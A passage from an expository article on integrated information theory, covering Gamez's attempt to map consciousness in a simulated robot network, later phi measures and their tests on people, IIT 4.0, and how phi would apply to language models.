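Gamez added the independent complexes himself, because he read Tononi's theory as making only the main complex conscious. Suppose a network has two complexes, with Φ values of 100 and 98, that share no neurons and exchange very little information. It would be arbitrary to call only one of them conscious, so his rule treats them as two separate consciousnesses. A complex with a Φ of 49 would not count because it falls below half the main complex's value, though the theory gives no reason to set the limit at half. The addition made no difference in the robot's network, because every other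 complex overlapped with the main one. That left 91 candidate neurons, about 0.5% of the total.

Tononi's 2004 theory differs from Gamez's rule in some cases. It counts every complex as a subject, so the network would contain a great many subjects. It also counts silent neurons, so a silent main complex is as conscious as a busy one with the same wiring. Under Gamez's rule, the network is not conscious at any step when none of the 91 neurons fires.

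### What the neurons represent

To find out what each neuron represents, Gamez could not rely on ordinary behaviour, which activates only a small selection of the network's possible states. He used noise instead:

1. Choose a layer whose activity has a known meaning, and describe it in ordinary words, such as "red / blue visual input".
2. Switch off all other noise in the network. At each step, fire a random 20% of the neurons in the chosen layer, for about 10,000 steps.
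3. Pair each neuron in that layer with each internal neuron. Count how often both fire, neither fires or only one fires, allowing for delays of up to 5 steps for vision and 12 for movement.
4. Calculate the mutual information for each pair, and ignore values below 0.1 bits.

A neuron that fires 20% of the time has an entropy of −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits. An internal neuron that copied it perfectly would therefore share 0.72 bits with it, the highest possible value in this test.

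With noise in Vision Input, the Red and Blue Sensorimotor layers came close to 0.72. Emotion, Inhibition and Motor Output shared nothing above the threshold. With noise in Motor Integration, Eye Pan and Eye Tilt came close to the maximum one step later. The two Sensorimotor layers peaked after 12 steps, as expected from the 11-step delay in their connections plus one step to process the spike. Because Gamez supplied the noise and the delays matched the wiring, it is reasonable to interpret these links as causal.

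The result for Emotion is harder to accept because this layer switches on for red and off for blue. An observer who knew its state could make a good guess about what the robot was looking at or imagining. Gamez attributes the lack of mutual information to Emotion's many internal connections, which keep it active whatever Red Sensorimotor is doing.

The test would probably have missed a link to colour anyway. It compares neurons in pairs, but each neuron in Emotion receives signals from about 4,000 Sensorimotor neurons. A unit that fires when most of 101 fair coin flips land heads depends entirely on the flips, yet it shares only about 0.005 bits of information with any one of them. The test can detect neurons that respond to a particular spot in the image, but it is poorly suited to neurons that respond to the whole image. The noise also contained roughly equal amounts of red and blue at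 every step, so Emotion never received the equivalent of a red or blue scene.

### The two recordings

Gamez applied his rule to two recordings of the network's activity. One covers about 900 steps of normal behaviour, including one imagined search for a red object. The Inhibition layer was the most active, followed by Emotion.

For the other recording, which lasted 100 steps, he cut all the connections within and between layers and fired 5% of the neurons in every layer at each step. This spread activity evenly over the network, including neurons that are rarely active in normal behaviour. A network without connections has a Φ of zero, so the prediction is about which neurons would be conscious if the same activity occurred in the connected network.

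With noise everywhere, the predicted consciousness matches the main complex. During behaviour it shrinks to neurons in Emotion and Inhibition, because none of the main complex's neurons in other layers fired. The noise test had found no representations in either layer, so Gamez concluded that the network "would not have been conscious of anything" at the time. He meant that its experience would have had no content, not that it would have been unconscious.

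This conclusion depends on the doubtful result for Emotion. It also assumes that an experience gets its content from links to the senses and muscles. Gamez notes that Tononi's account of quality, which uses the informational relationships within the complex, might lead to a different conclusion.

Errors in the Φ values also affect the prediction, because Emotion and Inhibition may belong to separate complexes. If Gamez's values for each layer alone are right and no larger group has a higher Φ, Emotion would be the main complex and Inhibition an independent complex with almost the same Φ. The prediction for the behaviour recording would then cover almost the same neurons as before, but they would belong to two conscious subjects instead of one.

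Gamez's program produced a file for every time step in XML, a machine-readable markup language. Each file lists the firing neurons, what they represent, the complexes they belong to and their predicted consciousness. It also includes a separate rating of how closely the whole system resembles a human brain. He chose this format because it requires few assumptions about what the network's experience would be like. The files are almost impossible for people to read, so he suggested displaying their content in virtual reality, as a kind of debugger for conscious states.

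### Three theories, three maps

Gamez also made predictions from the theories of Aleksander and Metzinger. Neither theory had a formula, so he had to write definitions that a program could apply.

Aleksander emphasises depiction, the representation of a world "out there" from the system's own point of view. Gamez looked for neurons that have mutual information with both the senses and the position of the eye. He took the smaller of the two values as the amount of consciousness, because a neuron that responds strongly to the image alone is more like part of a photograph. A neuron that shares 0.4 bits with vision and 0.2 with eye position scores 0.2, which he then divides by the maximum of 0.72. Only the Red and Blue Sensorimotor layers receive both kinds of signal.

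Metzinger lists 11 constraints on conscious experience. His minimal notion of consciousness requires three of them, which are a coherent model of the world, a sense of the present moment, and transparency, meaning that the system does not recognise its model as a model. Gamez measured coherence by Φ. For the sense of the present, he required a neuron's best complex to include at least one of the three layers with internal feedback (Motor Cortex, Emotion and Inhibition). Almost every neuron met both requirements. He left out transparency because he had no way to detect it and no reason to think the network had less of it than a brain.

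| Theory | Neurons that could be conscious | Conscious during behaviour | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tononi | 91, in seven layers | Firing neurons in Emotion and Inhibition | None |
| Aleksander | Up to 8,192, in Red and Blue Sensorimotor | Firing neurons in those two layers | Red and blue shapes in an outside world |
| Metzinger | Almost the whole network | Almost all firing neurons | All active visual and motor information |

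The maps based on Tononi's and Aleksander's theories share no neurons during behaviour. Under Tononi's theory, the network would usually choose and carry out eye movements unconsciously. Under Aleksander's, it would choose them unconsciously but carry them out consciously. The layers his theory predicts to be conscious respond the same way to real and imagined images, so the network could not tell whether it was planning or acting. Under Metzinger's theory, it would consciously plan its movements and consciously see the results.

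The maps depend on Gamez's definitions as well as on the theories. Another of Metzinger's constraints is offline activation, the ability to run the model without current input. If Gamez had applied it to each neuron, Vision Input and Motor Output, which contain about half the network, would not have counted. The Metzinger map uses the same estimates of Φ as the Tononi map, so it may contain some of the same errors, but the Aleksander map does not use Φ.

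Gamez considered the disagreement useful because precise predictions can be shown to be wrong. He expected better brain scans, and robots that could report their conscious states, to eliminate the inaccurate theories. This network could not report anything, so the comparison shows that the theories conflict but not which map is best.

### Overlap and calibration

The rule selects one complex, but many overlapping complexes had similar values of Φ. Gamez called it somewhat arbitrary to treat only the complex with the highest Φ as conscious. He suggested that several overlapping complexes might form a single consciousness, with its boundary where Φ changes steeply from one complex to the next.

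In this network, such a consciousness would have strong links between Inhibition and Vision Input, but only weak links among the neurons of Vision Input. Gamez thought this resembled human experience, in which people seem more aware of their relationship to the world than of how the world's parts relate to one another. This pattern fits less well with the unity of experience that Φ is meant to capture.

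The other problem was calibration, because nobody had measured the Φ of a waking human brain. Gamez would have liked to report, for example, that the network had 5% of the consciousness of an average waking person. Without a reference value, he regarded the figure of 103 as meaningless in absolute terms and published only the relative distribution of consciousness across the neurons. He compared the missing value to the platinum bar that once defined the metre, and suggested starting the calibration with realistic simulations of brain tissue.

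A value for the human brain would help only if researchers calculated it with the same noise level and connection scaling. Calibration also matters for very small networks. Herzog and colleagues had argued that a network of fewer than ten neurons could satisfy many leading theories of consciousness. A calibrated scale might show that such networks have only a tiny amount of consciousness, which is easier to accept than the unqualified claim that they are conscious.

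### Patterns in data

Even an exact calculation of Φ would have described a network that existed only as data in ordinary PCs. Each neuron was a set of stored numbers. When one neuron inhibited another, a processor read some of these numbers, calculated new ones and stored them, using the same circuits for every neuron. Gamez analysed the simulated network, not these circuits. He recommended repeating the analysis at other levels, including memory addresses, to learn more about the difference between simulated and physical systems.

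Gamez returned to the problem in 2014 in *Are Information or Data Patterns Correlated with Consciousness?* He considers the hypothesis that a pattern in data can be enough for consciousness, whatever the data's physical form. If so, a pattern that accompanies consciousness in a brain would also accompany it in a silicon chip, a country's economy or a muddy puddle. The 2008 predictions need an assumption of this kind, because a simulated neuron and a biological one have little in common apart from patterns.

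Gamez refers to data rather than information because he follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who defines information as data with meaning. Entropy and mutual information don't depend on meaning, so by this definition Φ measures the integration of data. In the robot's network, for example, the main complex had the highest Φ, although its active neurons represented nothing according to the noise test.

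To test the hypothesis on a brain, a researcher has to choose what to measure, which Gamez calls a level of abstraction. The obvious choice is the firing of neurons. But if only the pattern matters, other data sets are just as legitimate, such as whether each group of neurons has fired an odd or even number of times in the last second, or how far each neuron is from the North Pole. Gamez sets three requirements for a successful experiment:

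- The result must not depend on the observer's choice of level.
- The pattern must be absent from the unconscious brain at every level.
- The correlation must hold whatever physical structure carries the pattern.

The number of levels may be infinite, so nobody can check them all. A researcher could follow Tononi and use whichever level gives the highest Φ. But if that level were always the neurons, the result would fit equally well with the idea that consciousness requires the pattern to be in neurons. Gamez thought a good way to separate the two explanations would be to find the same pattern moving between levels, for instance from neurons to glia (the brain's supporting cells), while accompanying the same experience.

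Replacing a person's neurons with an equivalent chip would not help to decide between theories of consciousness, because the person would behave the same way and give the same reports whether or not the chip had removed their consciousness. An experiment on a computer would not help either, because researchers do not generally accept a computer's reports as measurements of consciousness. In 2008 Gamez had hoped that robots' reports would help.

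Gamez concluded that the "prospects are bleak" for proving that data patterns alone correlate with consciousness. He recommended looking for patterns at particular levels, such as the firing of neurons, and thought algorithms like Φ might be good at finding them. This leaves the 2008 predictions with little support, because evidence that high Φ in biological neurons accompanies consciousness would not show that high Φ in simulated neurons does.

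### The simulated network and the computer

Tononi and his colleagues go further and argue that a simulation's Φ is irrelevant. They hold that consciousness requires real causal power, which a simulated brain lacks. Tononi and Koch's *Consciousness* (2015) compares such a brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The computer itself does have causal power, so they would apply the theory to it.

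Two systems can do the same thing and have different Φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which presents the 2023 version of the theory, describes three small networks that could each control a tollbooth by opening the gate after eight coins. They respond to coins identically and pass through equivalent sequences of states. But their parts affect one another differently, so the theory assigns them different causal structures and therefore different experiences.

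*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to a computer. Findlay and colleagues modelled a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and so can simulate different systems without being rewired. They built the model from simple on-off units and had it simulate another system made of the same kind of units. The computer reproduced the other system's function completely, but according to the theory the two would not have the same experience. They also show that this holds whatever the simulated system does. They conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons of the person's brain, without reproducing the person's experience.

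Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, describes the causal structure of the model computer as fundamentally different from that of the system it simulates. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a real computer would probably break down into many parts without meaningful causal structure rather than count as one causal entity, whatever software it ran.

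If this is right, anyone who accepts the later theory should reject Gamez's map, even if its Φ values were exactly right. The PCs would have had the same causal structure if they had been running a spreadsheet. The 2004 theory's rule of analysing a system at the scale where Φ is highest already suggested this.

The argument is deduced from one theory, however, so it isn't independent evidence that computers are unconscious. Someone who thinks a perfect brain simulation would be conscious can take the result as a reason to doubt the theory. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls the theory a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, because it rules out consciousness in human-level AI on a conventional computer, regardless of the AI's organisation and behaviour.

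### The functionalist reply

Computational functionalists hold that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) respond to Findlay and colleagues. They agree that describing a system as a simulated brain does not make it conscious. But they argue that a simulation can also be a physical instance of the organisation it simulates, and that calling it a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious.

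Kanai and Ma illustrate this with two on-off variables, x and y, and an input. At each step, x takes y's previous value. The new y is on if exactly one of the previous x and the input was on. The output is x. Three machines could give identical outputs:

| Machine | What happens if someone holds y on |
|---|---|
| Two memory cells that update each other | Holding one cell on keeps x on from the next step |
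| A circuit with separate parts for every time step | Someone must hold a different part at each step |
| A table that lists the output for every history of inputs | The table has no part that corresponds to y |

Only the memory cells have the same internal organisation as the original system. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on that organisation, any machine that has it, including a computer, will share whatever consciousness the original has. They say their proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is meant to make opponents specify which part of the organisation a simulation lacks.

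Gamez's network might pass this kind of test. If someone overwrote the stored voltage of a neuron in Emotion, the neuron could fire when it otherwise would not, and the effects would spread through the simulated connections. But a biological neuron's voltage leaks away continuously, whereas SpikeStream updates the voltage only when a spike arrives. Whether this difference matters depends on the level of detail that consciousness requires, which Kanai and Ma leave open. They do not claim that any present computer has the right organisation.

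They also argue that treating the computer's hardware elements as the units is itself a decision made from outside, because a combination of many elements might better capture the system's own organisation. Defenders of integrated information theory can reply that they already search for the scale with the highest Φ. The remaining disagreement is over the theory's exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious at only one scale. Suppose some small circuits in a PC have a higher Φ than the simulated network they help run. Under the postulate, the network could not be conscious, but without it both the circuits and the network could be.

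A functionalist could keep Φ but drop the requirement to measure it in hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) outlines such a theory, in which Φ measures the integration of an abstract machine that could run on many kinds of hardware. Gamez did something close to this in 2008. But the proposal faces the problem he described in 2014, that experiments on brains may never separate the abstract pattern from the neurons that carry it.

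Albantakis expects the dispute to depend on which theory best explains human consciousness, where people can compare predictions with their own experience. Critics of integrated information theory answer with the unfolding argument. If engineers could replace a conscious system's mechanisms with ones the theory counts as unconscious, without changing its responses, then no experiment based on responses could show that the original mechanisms mattered. Albantakis replies that first-person experience supports a healthy adult's reports, and that the altered system would lack this experience. That reply works for people considering their own case, but an outside observer could not use it to tell the two systems apart.

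The two sides disagree much less about a machine with a separate physical circuit for each neuron in Gamez's network and a physical link for each connection. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain could be conscious if its causal structure closely resembled that of a natural one. Tononi's followers could not dismiss such a machine as merely virtual and would have to calculate its Φ. A corrected version of Gamez's map would then be a prediction about a physical object.

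## 2009 to 2026: cheaper estimates, tests on people and comparisons

Gamez's map of the robot's network went wrong because he could examine only a small sample of the possible divisions, and the 2008 φ takes even more computation than the Φ he used. Gamez (2014), in *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*, puts the practical limit of Tononi's algorithms at about 20 elements. Some researchers looked for quicker estimates, while others redefined phi so that they could calculate it from a recording, which also made it easier to test on people.

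### Estimates for larger networks

Aleksander and Gamez (2009), in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, avoided most of the calculation by studying networks whose behaviour is easy to describe. Each layer was a 98-by-98 grid of 9,604 neurons. The neurons were "weightless", meaning each one looked up its output in a table of stored input patterns and responded at random if nothing matched. After training on pictures of four famous faces, a layer with 32 random connections per neuron consistently settled into one of the faces.

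The 2008 method compares a state with its possible causes one step earlier, but Aleksander and Gamez compared the final picture with all the starting states that could have led to it. If a quarter of the 2^9604 starting states lead to each face, settling on a face rules out three quarters of them, and the effective information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is very little for such a large network. With only six connections per neuron, two of the faces merged into one picture, which generated 1 bit.

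When each neuron connected only to a small square of neighbours, the layer often settled into a patchwork of several faces. Fewer starting states led to each result, so effective information rose above 2 bits, but the patchworks resembled nothing the network had been trained on. For this reason, Aleksander and Gamez advised caution about treating integration as a measure of consciousness. They had calculated effective information only for whole networks. Finding φ would also have required comparing the whole with its parts, and they could only guess where the complexes were.

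In 2011 Gamez and Aleksander proposed liveliness as a substitute for the 2008 φ. Like φ, it depends on the network's current state, but it uses the causal relationships between neurons to find the areas where integration is highest, and the computation it requires grows much more slowly with the size of the network. In their test networks, liveliness approximated φ reasonably well for some patterns of wiring. Researchers can check the approximation only in networks small enough to compute φ itself. For a network of 10,000 neurons, they would have to assume that the wiring is of a kind for which liveliness works.

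Another option is to keep the definition of phi and examine fewer divisions. *Measuring Integrated Information* describes a method by Toker and Sommer, who use clusters in a network to choose a few divisions that are likely to be weak, then take the lowest result. This lets them analyse networks with hundreds of elements. A similar idea would have helped Gamez, whose sampling missed the weak division between one layer and the rest of the group.

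In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) tested several approximations and simpler substitutes against the 2014 version of Φ, using networks of three to six units. They note that some of these measures had been useful in practice, but that nobody had shown they measured integration as the theory defines it.

### Phi from a recording

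The 2004 Φ requires noise in half of the system, and the 2008 φ treats all past states as equally likely. Neither works well for a recorded voltage, which has no natural maximum and therefore no unique distribution in which every state is equally likely. Barrett and Seth replaced these hypothetical past states with the ones the system had actually been in. Their measure, Φ_E (the E stands for "empirical"), is based on the difference

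ei = MI(X(t − τ); X(t)) − Σ MI(Mₖ(t − τ); Mₖ(t))

where M₁ and M₂ are the two parts of the system X, and τ is the number of time steps between the past and present states. The first term is how much the whole system's present state reveals about its past. The sum is how much the parts reveal about their own pasts. Φ_E is the difference at the weakest bipartition.

Estimating these quantities directly can take more data than anyone can collect. If the activity is Gaussian, however, covariances are enough:

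MI(X(t − τ); X(t)) = ½ log₂ (|COV(X)| / |COV(X given its past)|)

The lower matrix contains the variances and covariances that remain after the best linear prediction from the past.

For example, suppose eight units form a ring, and each unit's value is 0.25 times one neighbour's previous value plus fresh noise with a variance of 1. The variance of each unit is then 1/(1 − 0.25²) = 1.067. Knowing that neighbour's previous value reduces the variance to 1, which gives ½ log₂ 1.067 = 0.047 bits of information per unit, or 0.372 bits for all eight. Cutting the ring into two arcs of four breaks the links into two units and leaves 0.279 bits, so Φ_E is 0.372 − 0.279 = 0.093 bits.

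Barrett and Seth calculated Φ_E for this ring and several other networks of eight linear units. They published the results in nats, which the table converts to bits:

| Network | Φ_E |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.047 |
| One-way ring | 0.093 |
| Two-way ring | 0.185 |
| Two-way ring with a few long-range shortcuts | 0.183 to 0.187 |
| Every unit linked to every other with a strength of 1/14 | 0.115 |
| Best network found with two incoming connections per unit | 0.361 |
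| Best network found with a fixed total input per unit | 0.428 |

All connections in the first four networks have a strength of 0.25. The weakest link contains one connection in the chain, two in the one-way ring and four in the two-way ring, which explains the doubling from row to row. The shortcuts make the ring a small-world network but hardly change Φ_E. A genetic algorithm produced the two best networks, which have very uneven wiring, like those found in the earlier searches for high Φ.

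The values are far smaller than those from 2003 because the noise is much stronger. At the noise level that Tononi and Sporns used, a single connection of strength 0.25 would contribute about 14.6 bits to Φ, roughly 300 times as much as here.

Barrett and Seth proposed a second measure, Φ_AR, for activity that is not Gaussian. It applies the same formula to the errors of linear predictions. When they gave their networks noise with a strongly skewed distribution, the values stayed about the same, but the networks themselves were still linear. Like Granger causality, Φ_AR would not detect a unit that switches on when exactly one of its two inputs was on.

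Φ_E gives one value for a whole stretch of activity with steady statistics. If it measured consciousness, a person's level of consciousness would stay constant during such a stretch and change when the brain's functional connectivity changed. This fits ordinary experience better than the sudden jumps in the 2008 φ of a simple counter.

### Trouble at the weakest link

Like the older measures, Φ_E is awkward because researchers choose the weakest division by its normalised value but report its value before normalisation. One of the rings with shortcuts has two almost equally weak divisions, with normalised values of 0.0213 and 0.0218. The first is chosen, so the reported Φ_E is 0.183 bits, although the second division's value before normalisation is only 0.139 bits.

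The correct answer is 0.183 bits, but a small error in the data can make the other division look weaker. In ten simulated recordings of 3,000 time steps, Barrett and Seth got close to the correct value six times and close to the wrong one four times. With 10,000 steps, they got close to the correct value only four times out of ten.

Even the true value of Φ_E, not just its estimates, jumped suddenly when they gradually weakened a connection in one of their best networks. The jump came at the point where a different division became the weakest. Leaving out the normalisation would remove the jump but bring back lopsided divisions with trivially small values. Reporting the normalised value would also remove it, but the result would no longer be an amount of information.

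Barrett and Seth took this as a reason to doubt that phi is a fundamental quantity like mass. They added that its value depends on the choice of variables. For example, if two units each add up both units' previous values, multiply the total by 0.4 and add their own independent noise, Φ_E is 0.124 bits. Describing the same pair by the sum and difference of their values makes Φ_E zero. The sum depends only on the previous sum, and the difference is fresh noise at every step, so the two new variables are independent. Seth and colleagues had raised the same objection to the 2004 Φ.

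Causal density avoids the jumps because it needs no normalisation. Barrett and Seth suggest that phi is, loosely speaking, a kind of causal density that measures only the weakest two-way link between two halves of a system. Neural complexity (C_N) is calculated only from the units' simultaneous values. In the one-way ring these are independent, so C_N is zero, although Φ_E is 0.093 bits and eight of the 56 possible links are causal. For two unconnected pairs of correlated units, C_N is positive and Φ_E is zero.

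Barrett and Seth describe a measure that combines the two approaches. Their "bipartition causal density" averages the transfer entropy across every division of a system, which adds the direction of time to C_N. It would give a positive score to the ring but also, like C_N, to the unconnected pairs.

### Tests on people

Lee and colleagues (2009) applied Tononi and Sporns's 2003 algorithm to EEGs of people given the anaesthetic propofol, using eight channels, few enough for an exhaustive search. According to Gamez's summary, information integration in the gamma band (the fastest of the usual EEG rhythms) was higher when people were conscious. The theory predicts this, but Van Putten and Stam found the opposite when they tested C_N in neurological patients.

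The result only modestly supports the 2003 Φ. With an EEG, researchers have to add the noise to a mathematical model of the recording, so its effects depend on the model as well as the brain. The electrodes also pick up overlapping signals, as they did in the test of C_N. Muscles near the scalp produce fast electrical activity and relax under anaesthesia, so part of the difference in the gamma band might not come from the brain.

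In 2012 Barrett, Seth and colleagues also studied people given propofol, but they measured Granger causality between two regions of the cortex. This measure rose in most subjects as they lost consciousness. For a system of two elements, weighted causal density is the average strength of the two links, so it rose too for this pair of regions. It should have fallen if high causal density is a sign of consciousness.

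However, causal density is meant to describe a whole network. A cortex divided into 20 regions has 380 possible links, and most of them could weaken while the links between two regions became stronger. The unweighted version might not change even for this pair if both links were significant throughout. The links may also reflect an unrecorded third region or a strong rhythm instead of direct influence. The study shows that Granger causality between one pair of regions is a poor indicator of consciousness, but not whether causal density across the cortex rises or falls under propofol.

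Other experiments came closer to disturbing the system and measuring its response. Researchers activated part of the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and recorded the effect with EEG. Gamez reports that in work by Massimini, Ferrarelli and their colleagues, the response spread farther and was more differentiated in conscious people. In 2013 Casali and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index, a number that uses a compression algorithm to measure how varied and widespread the response is. The index reliably tracked people's level of consciousness.

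The index has a better record in tests on people than any version of phi, but it doesn't calculate phi. The experimenter stimulates one place at a time and does not look for a weakest division or a main complex. The index's success therefore gives little evidence about which formula is right.

Gamez raises a further difficulty for any test of this kind, which is that a brain in deep sleep still has some integrated information, although people in that state seem to be unconscious. Researchers could count only values above a threshold as consciousness. That would be reasonable for a practical test, but it would contradict Tononi's claim that integrated information and consciousness are the same thing. Anyone who defends this claim has to say that deep sleep involves a small amount of experience that nobody remembers or reports.

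### Six measures on the same networks

By the late 2010s researchers had several versions of phi for recorded activity. Mediano, Seth and Barrett tested five of them and causal density in *Measuring Integrated Information*. They used linear units with Gaussian noise so they could calculate the results from the wiring.

Their simplest network was the pair of units described above, in which each unit adds both units' previous values and multiplies the sum by 0.4. They varied the correlation between the two units' noise. As this correlation approaches 1, the units become copies of each other, so a good measure should fall to zero. The figures in the last column of the table are calculated from the formulas for this pair as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9.

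| Measure | What it is based on | Effect of correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Φ (Barrett and Seth's Φ_E) | Information lost when the system is split | Falls from 0.12 to −0.65 bits |
| Φ̃, stochastic interaction | Uncertainty about the past gained when the system is split | Rises from 0.30 to 1.24 bits |
| ψ, integrated synergy | Information about the future that the parts provide only together | Falls from 0.28 to 0.02 bits |
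| Φ*, decoder-based | Accuracy lost by a decoder that ignores links between the parts | Falls towards zero |
| Φ_G, geometric | Distance from the nearest model without links between the parts | No change |
| Causal density | Average transfer entropy between elements | Falls from 0.15 to 0.02 bits |

Φ becomes negative because it subtracts the same information twice. When the units are nearly identical, each one alone predicts most of what the pair predicts, so the information from the two separate predictions adds up to more than the information from the joint one. Mediano and his co-authors suggest reading Φ as a balance between information that the parts provide only together and information that they duplicate. A negative value makes sense as such a balance, but not as an amount of consciousness.

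Φ̃ has the opposite problem. It equals Φ plus the mutual information between the parts at the same moment, so it rises when the parts receive the same input, even if they influence each other no more than before. Edlund and colleagues used the same formula for the animats in the maze, so some of the φ they measured could reflect sensors and motors that varied together because of the maze.

The researchers next compared six networks of eight units. To make the comparison fair, they scaled each network's connections to the same overall strength, as Barnett and Buckley had recommended for C_N. They considered only the 35 ways of dividing a network into two groups of four, so that differences in normalisation could not affect the results.

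The one-way ring came first on four of the six measures (Φ, ψ, Φ* and Φ_G), and a network that a genetic algorithm had optimised for Φ_E came first on the other two. The fully connected network came last on all six. The order was very different from what the networks' structure would suggest. The rankings by Φ_G and ψ correlated at about −0.4 with a ranking by small-world structure, so networks with more complex wiring tended to integrate less by those two measures.

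In Barrett and Seth's earlier results, the two-way ring scored twice as high as the one-way ring. The order is reversed here because of the scaling: at an overall strength of 0.9, each connection has a strength of 0.9 in the one-way ring but only 0.45 in the two-way ring. The one-way ring's weakest link has half as many connections as the two-way ring's, but each is twice as strong, and a connection's effect grows faster than its strength. For example, the one-way ring's Φ rises from 0.093 bits at a strength of 0.25 to 2.4 bits at 0.9. Neither way of comparing the rings is obviously wrong, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which is more integrated.

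Finally, the researchers generated random networks with different densities of connections and different amounts of correlated noise, 50 for each combination. All the measures except Φ_G were highest at an intermediate density. Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density were highest when the average correlation between units was neither very low nor very high, as one would expect of a measure that balances differentiation with integration.

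From all the tests, they concluded that ψ, Φ* and causal density reflect both properties and are the most promising measures. Φ was erratic, Φ̃ mostly reflected correlated noise, and Φ_G mostly reflected the strength of the connections. The three recommended measures did not always behave alike. As the noise became more correlated, ψ rose slightly in the optimised network, and Φ* also rose in the random networks. The case for these three measures is clearest in the network of two units.

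ψ, Φ* and causal density also have practical drawbacks. Researchers disagree about how to define the duplicated information that ψ leaves out, and the value of ψ depends on the definition. There is no general method for calculating ψ or Φ* from continuous signals that are not Gaussian. There is one for causal density, but causal density doesn't identify which elements belong together, so it could not replace Φ in a prediction like Gamez's.

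### The current definition of phi

None of the measures for recorded activity is the phi of the current theory. The 2023 version, known as IIT 4.0, again requires a complete model of how each unit responds to the others. For a set of units in a particular state, the calculation works roughly like this:

1. Find the next state that the current state does most to bring about, and the previous state that did most to bring about the current one.
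2. Cut connections between parts of the set, replace the missing signals with noise, and measure how much less likely the chosen effect and cause become.
3. Keep the smaller of the two results.
4. Repeat for every way of cutting the set, and normalise each result by the largest value possible for that cut. The lowest normalised result identifies the weakest link, and its value before normalisation is the system's integrated information, φₛ.
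5. Repeat for every set of units. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest φₛ is a complex.

Step 3 excludes feedforward networks. If A influences B but B does not influence A, the smaller result is zero, and so is φₛ.

The new version also uses a different formula to measure differences between probabilities. Suppose a cut lowers the probability that a unit switches on from 0.9 to 0.5. The relative entropy used in 2008 includes both possible outcomes and gives 0.53 bits. The 2023 formula, p log₂(p/q), includes only the chosen outcome, here the unit switching on, and gives 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.76 bits for the same cut.

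The meaning of Φ has also changed. In 2004 it was the effective information across a set's weakest link. In 2023 φₛ has a similar role in identifying complexes. Φ is now the sum of many smaller values for the causes and effects specified by groups of units inside a complex, and for how these overlap. The theory treats this sum as the amount of consciousness.

Old values of Φ cannot be converted into new ones. The four-element chain to which Tononi assigned a Φ of 10 bits now has a Φ of zero. Comparing Gamez's network with a modern one would require calculating Φ for both from scratch by the same method.

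One proposal would replace Φ with several quantities, on the grounds that a higher Φ is not simply "more consciousness". Two systems could then differ in several respects without either being more conscious overall. This would make it harder to rank machines against animals or people, and the ability to do so was one of the original attractions of a single number.

### Language models

The networks behind today's chatbots are far too large for an exact calculation, but some results follow from their design. A typical language model produces each new piece of text by passing signals through a series of layers, and no signal returns to an earlier layer during that pass. If the simulated neurons are the elements, φₛ for a single pass is zero by the 2023 definition, however many neurons there are. The 2004 Φ could be well above zero, as it was for the chain.

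The model then takes its own output as input for the next piece of text. Whether this counts as a loop depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a researcher calculated empirical phi over many steps, the text could raise the value, much as the maze could for the animats.

The empirical measure Φ_E is also hard to apply to language models. It is undefined for a deterministic system, because nothing in such a system is uncertain, and a language model's layers normally compute the same values whenever they receive the same text. Any variation in a recording would have to come from the choice of text or from randomness in selecting each word. A high score could therefore reflect varied text as much as integration, just as an ordinary scene creates mutual information among a camera's photodiodes.

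The choice of elements is just as open. A researcher could use single simulated neurons, whole layers, or the vectors of numbers that represent each piece of text, and each choice would give a different network. Tononi and his colleagues would reject all of these, because they would analyse the chips that run the model.
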